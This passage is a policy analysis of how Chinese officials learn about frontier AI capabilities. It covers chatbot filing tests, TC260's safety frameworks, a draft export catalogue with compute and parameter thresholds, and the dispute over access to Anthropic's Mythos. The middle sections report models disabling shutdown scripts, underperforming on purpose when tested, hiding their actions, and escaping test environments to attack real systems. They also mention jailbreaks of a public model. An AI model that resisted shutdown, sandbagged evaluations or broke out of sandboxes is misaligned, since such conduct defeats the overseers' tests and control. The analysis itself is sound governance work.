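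The study measures public disclosure, and SemiAnalysis warned against reading it as proof that companies don't test. DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and red teaming. But officials who rely on published material would find a result before launch for only about one release in a hundred. For the rest, they would have to ask the company or run their own tests.

Regulators and security agencies have some legal power to demand cooperation from AI developers. The Interim Measures require providers of public AI services to assist inspectors, and the Data Security Law might cover a model's weights. CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory could use these powers only on an agency's behalf. This may already be happening, since some of Bit Wise's lawyers said the CAC had outsourced its chatbot tests to other institutions.

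A ChinaTalk contributor noted that two powerful open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out after Mythos without any visible sign of close official scrutiny. This is only an outsider's impression, and officials could have examined either model privately. If they did, they still let the developers publish the weights.

### From warnings to binding rules

Officials' concern about dangerous capabilities is easier to document than their testing for them. That concern has grown quickly since 2024, and officials have expressed it mostly in documents that don't bind companies. The table lists the main steps, starting with TC260's first framework. Its descriptions of the two older frameworks and the agent policy draw on the Reuters report in The Standard.

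| Step | Date | What it adds on dangerous capabilities | Does it bind companies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | A scenario in which a future AI acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power | No |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence; a principle of preventing loss of control | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force January 2026 | A call for better risk monitoring and safety supervision | It is law, but contains no duty to test or disclose |
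| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk | It sets expectations for developers; details depend on later standards |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Models that deceive testers; autonomous cyberattacks | No, though regulators may use it as a yardstick |
| National standard on agent safety | Drafting under way in September 2026 | Not yet known | It would |
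| Comprehensive AI law | Officials promised faster work in November 2026 | Safety rules for the whole life of a model | It would |

The first framework held that loss of control over future AI could not be ruled out. The second kept the general structure but, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, refined the classes of risk and introduced principles for grading them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reads the second framework as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

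TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the work and that the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre helped write the framework. Version 3.0 cites industry reports of things that models had already done. One model kept working after a user told it to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were in an evaluation and performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The last example resembles the July 2026 incident in which agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

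TC260 recognises that such behaviour casts doubt on safety tests. If a model can tell when it is being tested and hide its abilities, a low score may be poor evidence that it lacks them. The same problem would affect the CAC's test accounts, CAICT's evaluations and any foreign institute's work. TC260 also complains that outsiders find it hard to audit the safeguards of closed models and that users can remove those of open ones.

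The framework's preface describes AI as showing signs of speeding up its own improvement, and the framework calls for research on common standards for catastrophic risks. But it also makes promoting innovation the "first priority", which helps explain why so much of this remains advice.

Some of that advice could eventually require officials to measure capabilities. The framework grades risk partly by a system's "level of intelligence" and partly by where and how widely people use it. Version 3.0 has five grades, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews. To grade a model, someone would have to judge its level of intelligence, which would be hard without testing it.

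The framework also has some indirect force. Wen Yuheng, a law professor who discussed it on state television in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a ruler that regulators can measure a company against. A developer that ignores the framework takes a risk, particularly if it needs those regulators to accept its next chatbot.

In a May 2026 policy on AI agents, the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and said that users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions. These expectations concern control of the product and, in Reuters' account, don't include reporting an agent's hacking skills to the state.

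Framework 3.0 adds more detail on agents in an appendix. OhmyNews likens the framework's approach to personnel management: every agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the company revokes its credentials when it retires the agent. These controls could make it much easier to trace an agent that misbehaves, but they don't show what the underlying model can do.

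The national standard on agent safety may become the first binding rule on testing for dangerous capabilities. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first mandatory standard of its kind in the world. How much it helps the government avoid surprise will depend on what the drafters decide to test. They could require developers to show only that an agent stays within its permissions, or also to test what it can do once it exceeds them. The government would learn far more from the second option. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, which gives some reason to expect that the standard will include such tests.

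The NDRC made the broadest promise on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警 学者：减缓取代和创造间"时间差"冲击*. In August, a Chinese diplomat had told a UN meeting only that research into such legislation was accelerating, NDTV's *Explained* reports.

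Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. Existing rules cover incidents and many vulnerabilities. A duty to disclose safety risks would be new, and a model's ability to break into computer systems could reasonably count as such a risk. If the future law treats it as one, a company with an equivalent of Mythos might have to disclose that ability even if nothing had gone wrong.

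It is unclear who would receive these disclosures. SBS and Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* both use words that suggest publication. If the disclosures were published, foreign governments would learn as much from them as Beijing does, unlike with the CAC's confidential filings. Báo Mới also reports that the NDRC plans transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under supervision, so any new duty might take effect slowly.

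In the same briefing, Wang said a Chinese model had recently helped in the response to an international security incident. Sina's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026) doesn't name the model, but Wang was probably referring to GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face said it used to analyse the July break-in. If so, a foreign company's public statement gave Chinese officials useful evidence about a Chinese model's cyber capabilities.

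### Could the existing filing include capability tests?

China may not need a new law to start testing models for dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that it could extend its existing pre-deployment assessments, which cover content, to catastrophic risks. They point out that this extension would fit China's emergency planning. The national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law already distinguishes prevention and early warning from response and recovery, and tests for dangerous capabilities would serve the first two.

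TC260 could use standards to add tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. There is a good precedent for this, since the question banks and pass marks that companies now prepare for come from TC260's work, not from the Interim Measures.

The extra paperwork would be small. Under the current standard, a company needs at least 50 questions for each of the most serious risks. Three new risks would need

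3 × 50 = 150 questions

The existing minimums add up to 1,130 questions in a bank of at least 2,000, so the new minimums would fit without enlarging it.

But questions of this kind would produce another content test, which a model could pass by refusing to answer. To measure hacking ability, testers would have to give the model a deliberately vulnerable computer system, suitable tools and plenty of time, then see whether it broke in. They would also need a version of the model without the usual refusals, or another way around them. An ordinary test account provides neither the tools nor the unrestricted model. TC260 could write such requirements into a standard, though meeting them would take companies and officials much more work than the present tests do.

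Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, has acknowledged that testing is already a weak point. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. His list of gaps covers defects and protection but does not include tests of what an attacker could do with a model.

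In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This would be sensible, because the CAC accepts too many services to examine each one in depth. Companies' results could help it pick out the few models that need a serious test, which an institute such as CAICT could then run. This would work only if companies reported high scores honestly, knowing that a high score might delay their launch.

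Officials would also have to decide what happens after a worrying result. Otherwise, the CAC could learn that a model is dangerous and have no agreed procedure for dealing with it. Under the present standard, a company is supposed to make its model's answers more acceptable. The standard has no equivalent of Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines, at which development or release might stop. Frontier safety policies, the advance safety commitments that Zhang and colleagues recommend, would fill this gap. California has required large developers to publish such policies since January 2026.

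The government could still improvise a delay to a model's release. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished writing its rules, according to The Standard. But the leadership's instructions give officials reasons both for and against such a delay. On 16 October 2026, the State Council called for stronger assessment of AI risks in a discussion that was mostly about spreading AI through the economy, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*. An official who delayed a leading model would therefore have to justify the economic cost.

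One of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios describes a bolder solution, in which the CAC changes its registry rules in September 2026 to require companies to report every major update, assess themselves for catastrophic cyber risks and give the government exclusive access. These invented rules are separate from Framework 3.0, the real but non-binding document that TC260 published that month.

New standards alone could probably bring capability tests to public chatbots, if the CAC were willing to enforce them through the filing. They could not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes those models and a technical standard cannot widen the scope of the rule it supports. Covering them would take an amendment to the Measures or a new law. The NDRC's promised standards for the whole life cycle of AI could cover a model during training, but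 only if the law behind them also applies to developers that have not yet offered the model to anyone.

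## Registration and licensing of AI exports since October 2026

The AI rules described so far mostly apply when a company launches a service in China. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry issued Announcement 48, which covers technology exports. It lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and requires companies to register before exporting any of them. It also contains a draft that would ban some of these exports and require licences for the others. Registration gives MOFCOM a new source of information about Chinese models, but only about those whose technology a company plans to export.

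### A duty in force and a draft

Since 2001 China has had a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, as Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue* explains. They can export other technologies freely but must register the contract. The Catalogue already covered some AI. In 2020, Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

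Announcement 48 would add 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies. Six of the prohibited technologies and 17 of the restricted ones concern AI, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The others concern biomedicine and solar power.

| | Interim registration | Draft Catalogue entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since 16 October 2026 | Open for comment until 15 November 2026 |
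| What the exporter must do | Register before exporting any of the 40 technologies | Get a licence for 26 of them and not export the other 14 |
| Exports already under way | Must register if not yet complete | Depends on the final text |
| End date | When the revised Catalogue takes effect | None |

JT&N stresses that registration is not a licence and that the draft's bans are not yet law. A company could therefore register the export of a technology that the draft would ban and then export it, unless the existing Catalogue already restricted it. But few companies would want to tell MOFCOM in writing that they were about to export something it planned to ban.

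By early December 2026 there was no sign that the two ministries had adopted the draft. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which appeared on 3 December, still describes it as a proposal, though the law firm may have written the text some weeks earlier. On 30 November, MOFCOM announced final export controls on certain legged robots, according to bdnews24's *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). But those controls come under the system for dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), which is separate from the Catalogue, as the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes.

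### What exporters have to register

MOFCOM published questions and answers along with the announcement, which the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). They list four situations in which a company must register:

1. It transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent.
2. It authorises someone abroad to use technology that is in China. JT&N gives the licensing of model weights as an example.
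3. The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.
4. MOFCOM explicitly requires registration in some other situation.

Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The hypothetical Hangzhou developer from the earlier sections might have signed a contract in June 2026 to supply a bank in Singapore with a model's weights and quarterly updates. If the model met one of the thresholds in the draft, the company would have to register before delivering the next update, because the export had begun but wasn't complete.

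Exporters must state the recipient, the technology's code in the list, its secrecy grade, and the user and end use on the form, according to ChinaTalk (2026), which studied the draft. They must also describe the circumstances of any export made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this requirement may refer to open-source releases and to code that a company shares within its own group. If so, the Hangzhou company might have to register before engineers at its Singapore office could use its training code.

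This is a small amount of written disclosure. None of the fields that ChinaTalk describes is for weights, test results or a test account. The technology code may be the most useful item, since a company that enters the code for large models is telling the ministry that it believes its model meets one of the thresholds. Officials might not already know this about a model that is not yet public.

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the Catalogue in which MOFCOM introduced interim registration alongside a draft. It concludes that Beijing is building a better data set before it decides what to license. It also suggests that MOFCOM is trying out ways of defining an AI export, which is harder for a model than for a metal ingot.

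The ministry's own explanation supports this reading. In its questions and answers, the ministry says registration is meant to show it what demand there is for exporting these technologies, make its management more scientific and guard against potential risks. The last purpose suggests that the ministry wanted more than data. A company that expects to need a licence next year has a reason to export its technology now, and registration lets the ministry see who is doing so.

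The registration data will cover only companies that are exporting, know about the rule and believe that it covers them. If the ministry finalises the Catalogue quickly, it will have only a few months of data. The registrations might show which kinds of deal are common, but they would be a poor guide to how many Chinese models are near the frontier.

### Manus and the July meetings

The third situation on the list closely matches the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that develops AI agents. Manus moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. Chinese officials then examined whether the company had needed an export licence. In March 2026 they summoned its chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, and barred them from leaving China, according to OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다* (2026). In April the NDRC, the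 state planner, ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

ChinaTalk writes that the new trigger "effectively codifies the Manus case". The government blocked that deal through an investment security review. Under the draft, a similar deal would need an export licence, and moving the company's headquarters abroad would not take its technology out of China's reach. For now, such a deal requires only registration, and only if the technology is on the list. The draft covers only agents that reach certain performance levels, so a less capable version of Manus might not qualify.

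With registration, the ministry would probably have learned about Manus sooner. A Beijing company has to register when it transfers its code to a new parent company in Singapore, which could be months before a foreign buyer appears. It's less clear what happens when a foreign investor buys only part of a company. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists actual control and minority investments among the open questions.

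In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials were looking into other AI start-ups besides Manus that had moved abroad, to establish whether they had broken export control laws. The report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, relied on unnamed sources. It mainly covered meetings that the commerce ministry had led over the previous month. Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and officials from the NDRC attended.

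The sources said participants discussed limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, open and closed, including unreleased ones. One said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two said the authorities were worried about Anthropic's Mythos. Neither the ministries nor the companies responded to Reuters. In October, however, the ministry said it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft, which is consistent with the Reuters report.

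The draft is milder than the ideas reported in July. It does not restrict foreign customers' use of Chinese models over the internet, and the ministry says companies will still be able to export most AI technology freely. It looks more like a proposal that Chinese legal experts made at a roundtable in May, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. The experts suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models.

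The companies may have persuaded officials to soften the rules, as they did with the generative AI rules in 2023, but Reuters did not report what the companies said, and it is not known whether they described their unreleased models. If they did, officials may have learned more from the meetings than they will from the registration forms.

### Three tests for a controlled model

The draft entry for frontier models would require a licence to export a model's core technology. This includes its weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and architecture, along with methods for improving training and for running the model faster. The entry applies if the model meets any one of three tests:

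- Its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, another name for the numbers that make up its weights.
- It has reached a "global leading level", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

The compute test's threshold of 10^26 FLOP has American precedents. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 executive order and in an export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May. California's frontier AI law also uses it. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the threshold. The largest training runs in China used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk.

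The size test catches more Chinese models because many of them use a design called mixture of experts. A model of this kind consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, the small piece of text that a model processes at one time. This saves computing power, which Chinese developers are short of. A common estimate of the compute needed to train a model is

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

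where the active parameters are those that the model uses for each token. Suppose the Hangzhou company trains a model with two trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is 9% of the 10^26 threshold. The company would have to train the same model on about 333 trillion tokens, 11 times as many, to reach that threshold. But the model has two trillion parameters in total, so it meets the size test and would need a licence.

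The next table compares it with two other invented models, all trained on 30 trillion tokens. The third is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute | Meets the compute test? | Meets the size test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hangzhou model | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No | Yes |
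| A slightly smaller version | 1.9 trillion | 50 billion | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| A dense model | 600 billion | 600 billion | 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |

The second row illustrates ChinaTalk's main objection to the size test. A developer could keep a model just below two trillion parameters, and it would probably be about as capable as the first model. The formula also leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. These stages can require a lot of compute, so a company close to the threshold would need to know whether they count.

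According to Epoch AI, only four Chinese models released between mid-2024 and October had more than two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan had models near or above one trillion. The number over the threshold will probably grow quickly, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters. A fixed threshold could soon cover models that are no longer near the frontier. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the Catalogue as they become outdated.

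The top-ten test is the vaguest of the three. A model can qualify through its overall performance, specialised abilities, global usage, safety, training efficiency or "other" measures, as assessed by "mainstream" testing organisations or large industry platforms in China or abroad. The draft doesn't specify which rankings count. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, names three that officials could use: Artificial Analysis, ArenaLM and OpenRouter. As ChinaTalk notes, such rankings often disagree, and a high place on one narrow measure might be enough. For example, a cheap, popular model of modest ability could qualify on usage alone.

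Akin reads the test as applying to a model's rank at the time of export. If the Hangzhou company signed a contract while its model was twelfth and delivered the weights after the model had risen to ninth, the company might need a licence that neither side had planned for. An unreleased model usually has no public ranking, so this test would often miss a model on the day its developer first published the weights. The other two tests don't have this problem, because the developer knows a model's size and training compute before releasing it.

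Developers could send objections to MOFCOM by email, fax or post, but there appears to be no public record of what they wrote. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance". Bloomberg itself expected the proposal to add to uncertainty in an industry that already faces strict content controls and possible American sanctions.

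### Hacking, agents and training data

Other entries in the draft concern what an AI system can do, which is more relevant to strategic surprise than the size of a model. The table lists the main AI entries other than the three tests, based on the summaries by Akin and Colville.

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | AI that writes malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI that helps find software flaws and meets certain benchmarks |
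| Agents | High-performance agents for those same sensitive settings | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents above certain levels |
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on its "important data" |
| Detecting AI-generated content | Very accurate systems for checking data that crosses China's borders | Other highly accurate detection systems |
| Language and voice | None | Advanced voice recognition; translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages |
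| Hardware | None | Some AI and memory chip designs; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

According to Colville, the prohibited hacking entry covers high success rates at producing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes (closed test environments) and self-replicating. The CAC's filing standard has no test for any of these abilities. The draft's hacking entries come closer to a capability test than any binding Chinese rule described earlier, and companies already have to apply them when deciding whether to register an export.

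But a company would have to measure these abilities to know whether its model reached the thresholds. The announcement tells exporters to judge for themselves, and the published descriptions don't require them to run a particular test or submit the results. A developer that had never tested its model for self-replication might honestly conclude that the entry didn't apply. The ministry would learn a lot more if it started asking exporters how they had reached their conclusions.

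The data entries could also give the government new information about what models are trained on. Core data is China's most sensitive legal category of data, and important data is the category below it. JT&N points out that a model trained on either kind could need a licence, or be subject to the ban, even if the data itself never left China. The draft exempts a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data, the company takes security measures, the model does not reproduce the data, and the data has not substantially improved the ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned. It also makes an exception for important data that is lawfully available to the public.

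If the limit refers to tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion of them could include

0.001 × 30 trillion = 30 billion tokens

of important data. To rely on this exception, the Hangzhou company would need a fairly detailed inventory of its training data. The draft does not appear to require companies to submit such an inventory, but officials could ask for it once it existed.

The exceptions for important data don't exempt a model from the three tests. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times combines these two entries, as if a model had to both be trained on important data and have two trillion parameters. The law firms and Colville treat them as separate, which would cover far more models.

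### Open weights, overseas servers and online access

A company's obligations also depend on how it makes its model available to foreign users. The table shows how the draft would treat a model that meets one of the three tests.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through an app, a website, an API or other online software | Not an export of the model's technology |
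| As a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not an export of the model's technology |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that the developer is about to publish | An export, with an automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
| From a customer's or another company's servers abroad | An export that would normally need an ordinary licence |

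The last row is an inference from the ministry's statement that deployment abroad counts as an export, with easier treatment where the risks are "relatively controllable". Z.AI, for example, offers models through Amazon Web Services. To put a new, closed model of more than two trillion parameters on Amazon's servers abroad, it would presumably need an ordinary licence, but it would need none if it had already published the weights.

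Officials describe the automatic licence as almost immediate. The Chinese phrase is 即报即出, roughly "report and export", and Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says exports could "proceed upon registration". The same treatment would cover some research with foreign partners and setting international standards. The ministry also promises easier terms for exports among members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

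Colville asks whether automatic licensing will be just paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. It sounds like paperwork from the description so far, but requiring companies to report before publishing gives the ministry a chance to intervene, and officials could tighten an existing licence more easily than create a new one. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that the proposal could create uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

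The automatic licence isn't available yet, and JT&N warns companies not to treat the draft's easier terms as exemptions already in force. A developer about to publish a very large model therefore has to work out whether the interim duty applies. Publication doesn't appear in any of the four situations, but an open licence authorises people abroad to use the weights, and the form has a place for exports without a contract, so a cautious company would probably register.

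If developers do this routinely, the state will get notice of open-weight models before their release, which the Interim Measures don't provide. The notice might be very short. Officials who heard about a model only a day before its weights went online would have no time to test it, although they would still know about it a day before foreign governments.

The exclusion for online access creates a much larger gap. If the Hangzhou company keeps its weights on its own servers in China and sells access through an API, it doesn't have to register, however capable the model is. It also doesn't have to register a model it uses only internally. MOFCOM would therefore learn the least from the most secretive developers. Stricter licensing of weights could even reduce what the ministry learns, by encouraging companies to close their models.

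### What developers did after the draft appeared

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have all reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, including Tencent's Hy4, released in November 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba has also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Ding and Anderson reported these changes in Bloomberg that November and wrote that the weaker models came "following a government proposal to ban such technology from being exported". The three companies' recent models are also better at defensive work.

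The draft may have contributed to all of this, but some of it might have happened anyway. The case that the draft contributed is stronger for the reduced hacking abilities than for Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights.

The draft would ban the export of AI that can attack critical infrastructure or government systems, and according to Akin, automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies. A company that wanted to publish a model's weights would therefore have good reason to keep the model's hacking abilities below the thresholds. Tencent and Moonshot acted within weeks of the draft.

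The timing fits less well than it first appears. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from a model's training was a good way to make misuse harder. Doing this thoroughly requires changes early in training, but models released in November had probably completed much of their training before 16 October. Developers could still have added refusals or adjusted the models in a few weeks. They may also have learned at the summer's meetings what was coming, though Reuters did not name Tencent or Moonshot among the companies there.

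The developers had other reasons. Z.AI's security reviews took place before the release of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment had given Moonshot good reason to be more careful with K3's successor. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. American companies had been restricting their most capable systems for months.

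Alibaba's decision is harder to attribute to the draft. The draft promises an automatic licence for open-source releases, and until the final version takes effect a company only has to register. If anything, these terms give companies a reason to publish weights early, and ChinaTalk expected them to rush out large models as a result. Alibaba already had some closed models in July. It also has a commercial reason to close more of them, because rivals can offer its open-weight models without paying it. But Alibaba took part in the meetings where officials discussed limits on the most advanced models, so it may have been responding to something that never appeared in the draft.

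No developer that Ding and Anderson quote or describe says it acted because of the draft. A company's internal messages, or a similar model that it trained before the summer and released unchanged, would be better evidence than the order of events. The draft most likely contributed to the weaker hacking abilities by adding to pressure that was already building. Commercial reasons alone could explain what Alibaba did with its weights.

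If Tencent kept a version of Hy4 with its full cyber abilities, Chinese officials and foreigners who tested the public version would underestimate what the company could build. MOFCOM would hear about the stronger version only if Tencent wanted to export it.

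## The 2026 request for access to Anthropic's Mythos

Beijing learns nothing about Mythos from its disclosure rules, because Anthropic does not offer its models in China. The CAC could block the model but couldn't make the company explain it. In April 2026 a Chinese think tank representative asked Anthropic for access, and the company refused. Over the following months Chinese officials complained, considered retaliation and opened talks with Washington. None of this appears to have given the Chinese government access to the model, although a China-linked group may have gained access another way, according to one report.

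Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in code. Anthropic launched it in April for a select group of companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. In June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use for hacking. Chinese officials had reason to worry that someone would turn Mythos against Chinese networks, and that Chinese companies could not use it to fix their systems first.

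### The request in Singapore

According to a New York Times report summarised in Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. The request came at a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It is unclear whether the representative wanted permission to query the model, a place for Chinese companies among its selected users, or the weights. Asking for the weights would have been extraordinary, so one of the other two seems more likely.

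The meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, an unofficial discussion that often helps prepare for formal talks, so the request was not a formal one from the Chinese government. American officials nevertheless told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it. The evidence for their view is not public, but the view is plausible because many Chinese think tanks work closely with the state, and a visiting scholar would have good reason to clear such a sensitive question beforehand.

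If Beijing approved the request, an official may have told the representative to make it, or the representative may have suggested it and met no objection.

Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about the exchange. Anthropic had already refused, so the officials were presumably worried about what the request revealed about Beijing's interest. If Beijing did approve the request, the Chinese government probably had no good access of its own in April, or at least wanted better access.

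The US government was also seeking wider use of Mythos at about the same time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on 17 April to discuss access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Washington was far more likely than Beijing to get access, and it also had legal power over Anthropic that it used two months later.

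### The June order and a report of suspected access

In June, days after Fable 5 came out, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to both models. Accounts of the order differ. Semafor reports that it limited the models to US citizens, which would have shut out even Anthropic's foreign employees. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report from August, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before providing the models to foreign entities anywhere. The two accounts may describe the same rule, because American export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

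Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from all users, and restored them after resolving the matter with the administration. The order formally changed little for Chinese companies, since Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025. It had more effect on other foreign customers, through whom a Chinese group might have reached the models.

Semafor also reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group this was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out.

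David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, publicly gave another explanation. He said the government had received a warning that users could jailbreak Fable 5, and that Amodei had called the problem minor and refused to fix it. According to a person close to the White House, the warning came from Amazon. Sacks did not mention China in the remarks Semafor quotes.

Both explanations could be true. Anyone who jailbroke Fable 5 might have gained hacking capabilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for selected companies. But Semafor's source spoke of access to Mythos itself, which would suggest a different kind of breach, perhaps through one of those companies.

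One anonymous account of a suspicion is weak evidence that the Chinese government had access to Mythos. "China-linked" could describe a criminal gang or a private company as easily as an intelligence service. If a state agency had access, officials could have tested Mythos directly and would have had less need for Anthropic's description. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone obtained the weights.

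### Complaints and possible retaliation

In August, unnamed people told Bloomberg that Chinese officials feared Mythos as an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for "normal purposes". This complaint resembles the request in Singapore, but it doesn't show that the same officials were behind both.

The Business Times reports that Beijing was not preparing immediate action against Anthropic. Officials were drawing up responses, such as sanctions or adding American developers to a restricted-entity list, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. These measures would do little to Anthropic, which has no business in China, and would not give officials any information about the model.

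Beijing has more leverage over Washington. In June it put export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of firms it says support the Chinese military. China could in theory offer to relax such measures in exchange for access to a model, but there is no public sign that it has tried.

Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, told Bloomberg that American AI companies could collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military. This concern complicates the demand for access, because a Chinese power company that used Mythos to check its control software would have to send that software to a model running on American servers.

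In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, made the concern official in an article on the risk to China's critical infrastructure. The Standard reports that he named both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. The article is better evidence of official concern than the August report because it is under Chen's name. But he could have written it from Anthropic's and OpenAI's public claims alone, so it doesn't show that his ministry had tested either model.

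### The AI incident channel

China and the United States had agreed to talk about AI before most of these complaints became public. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a safety protocol and that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for government talks a few days later.
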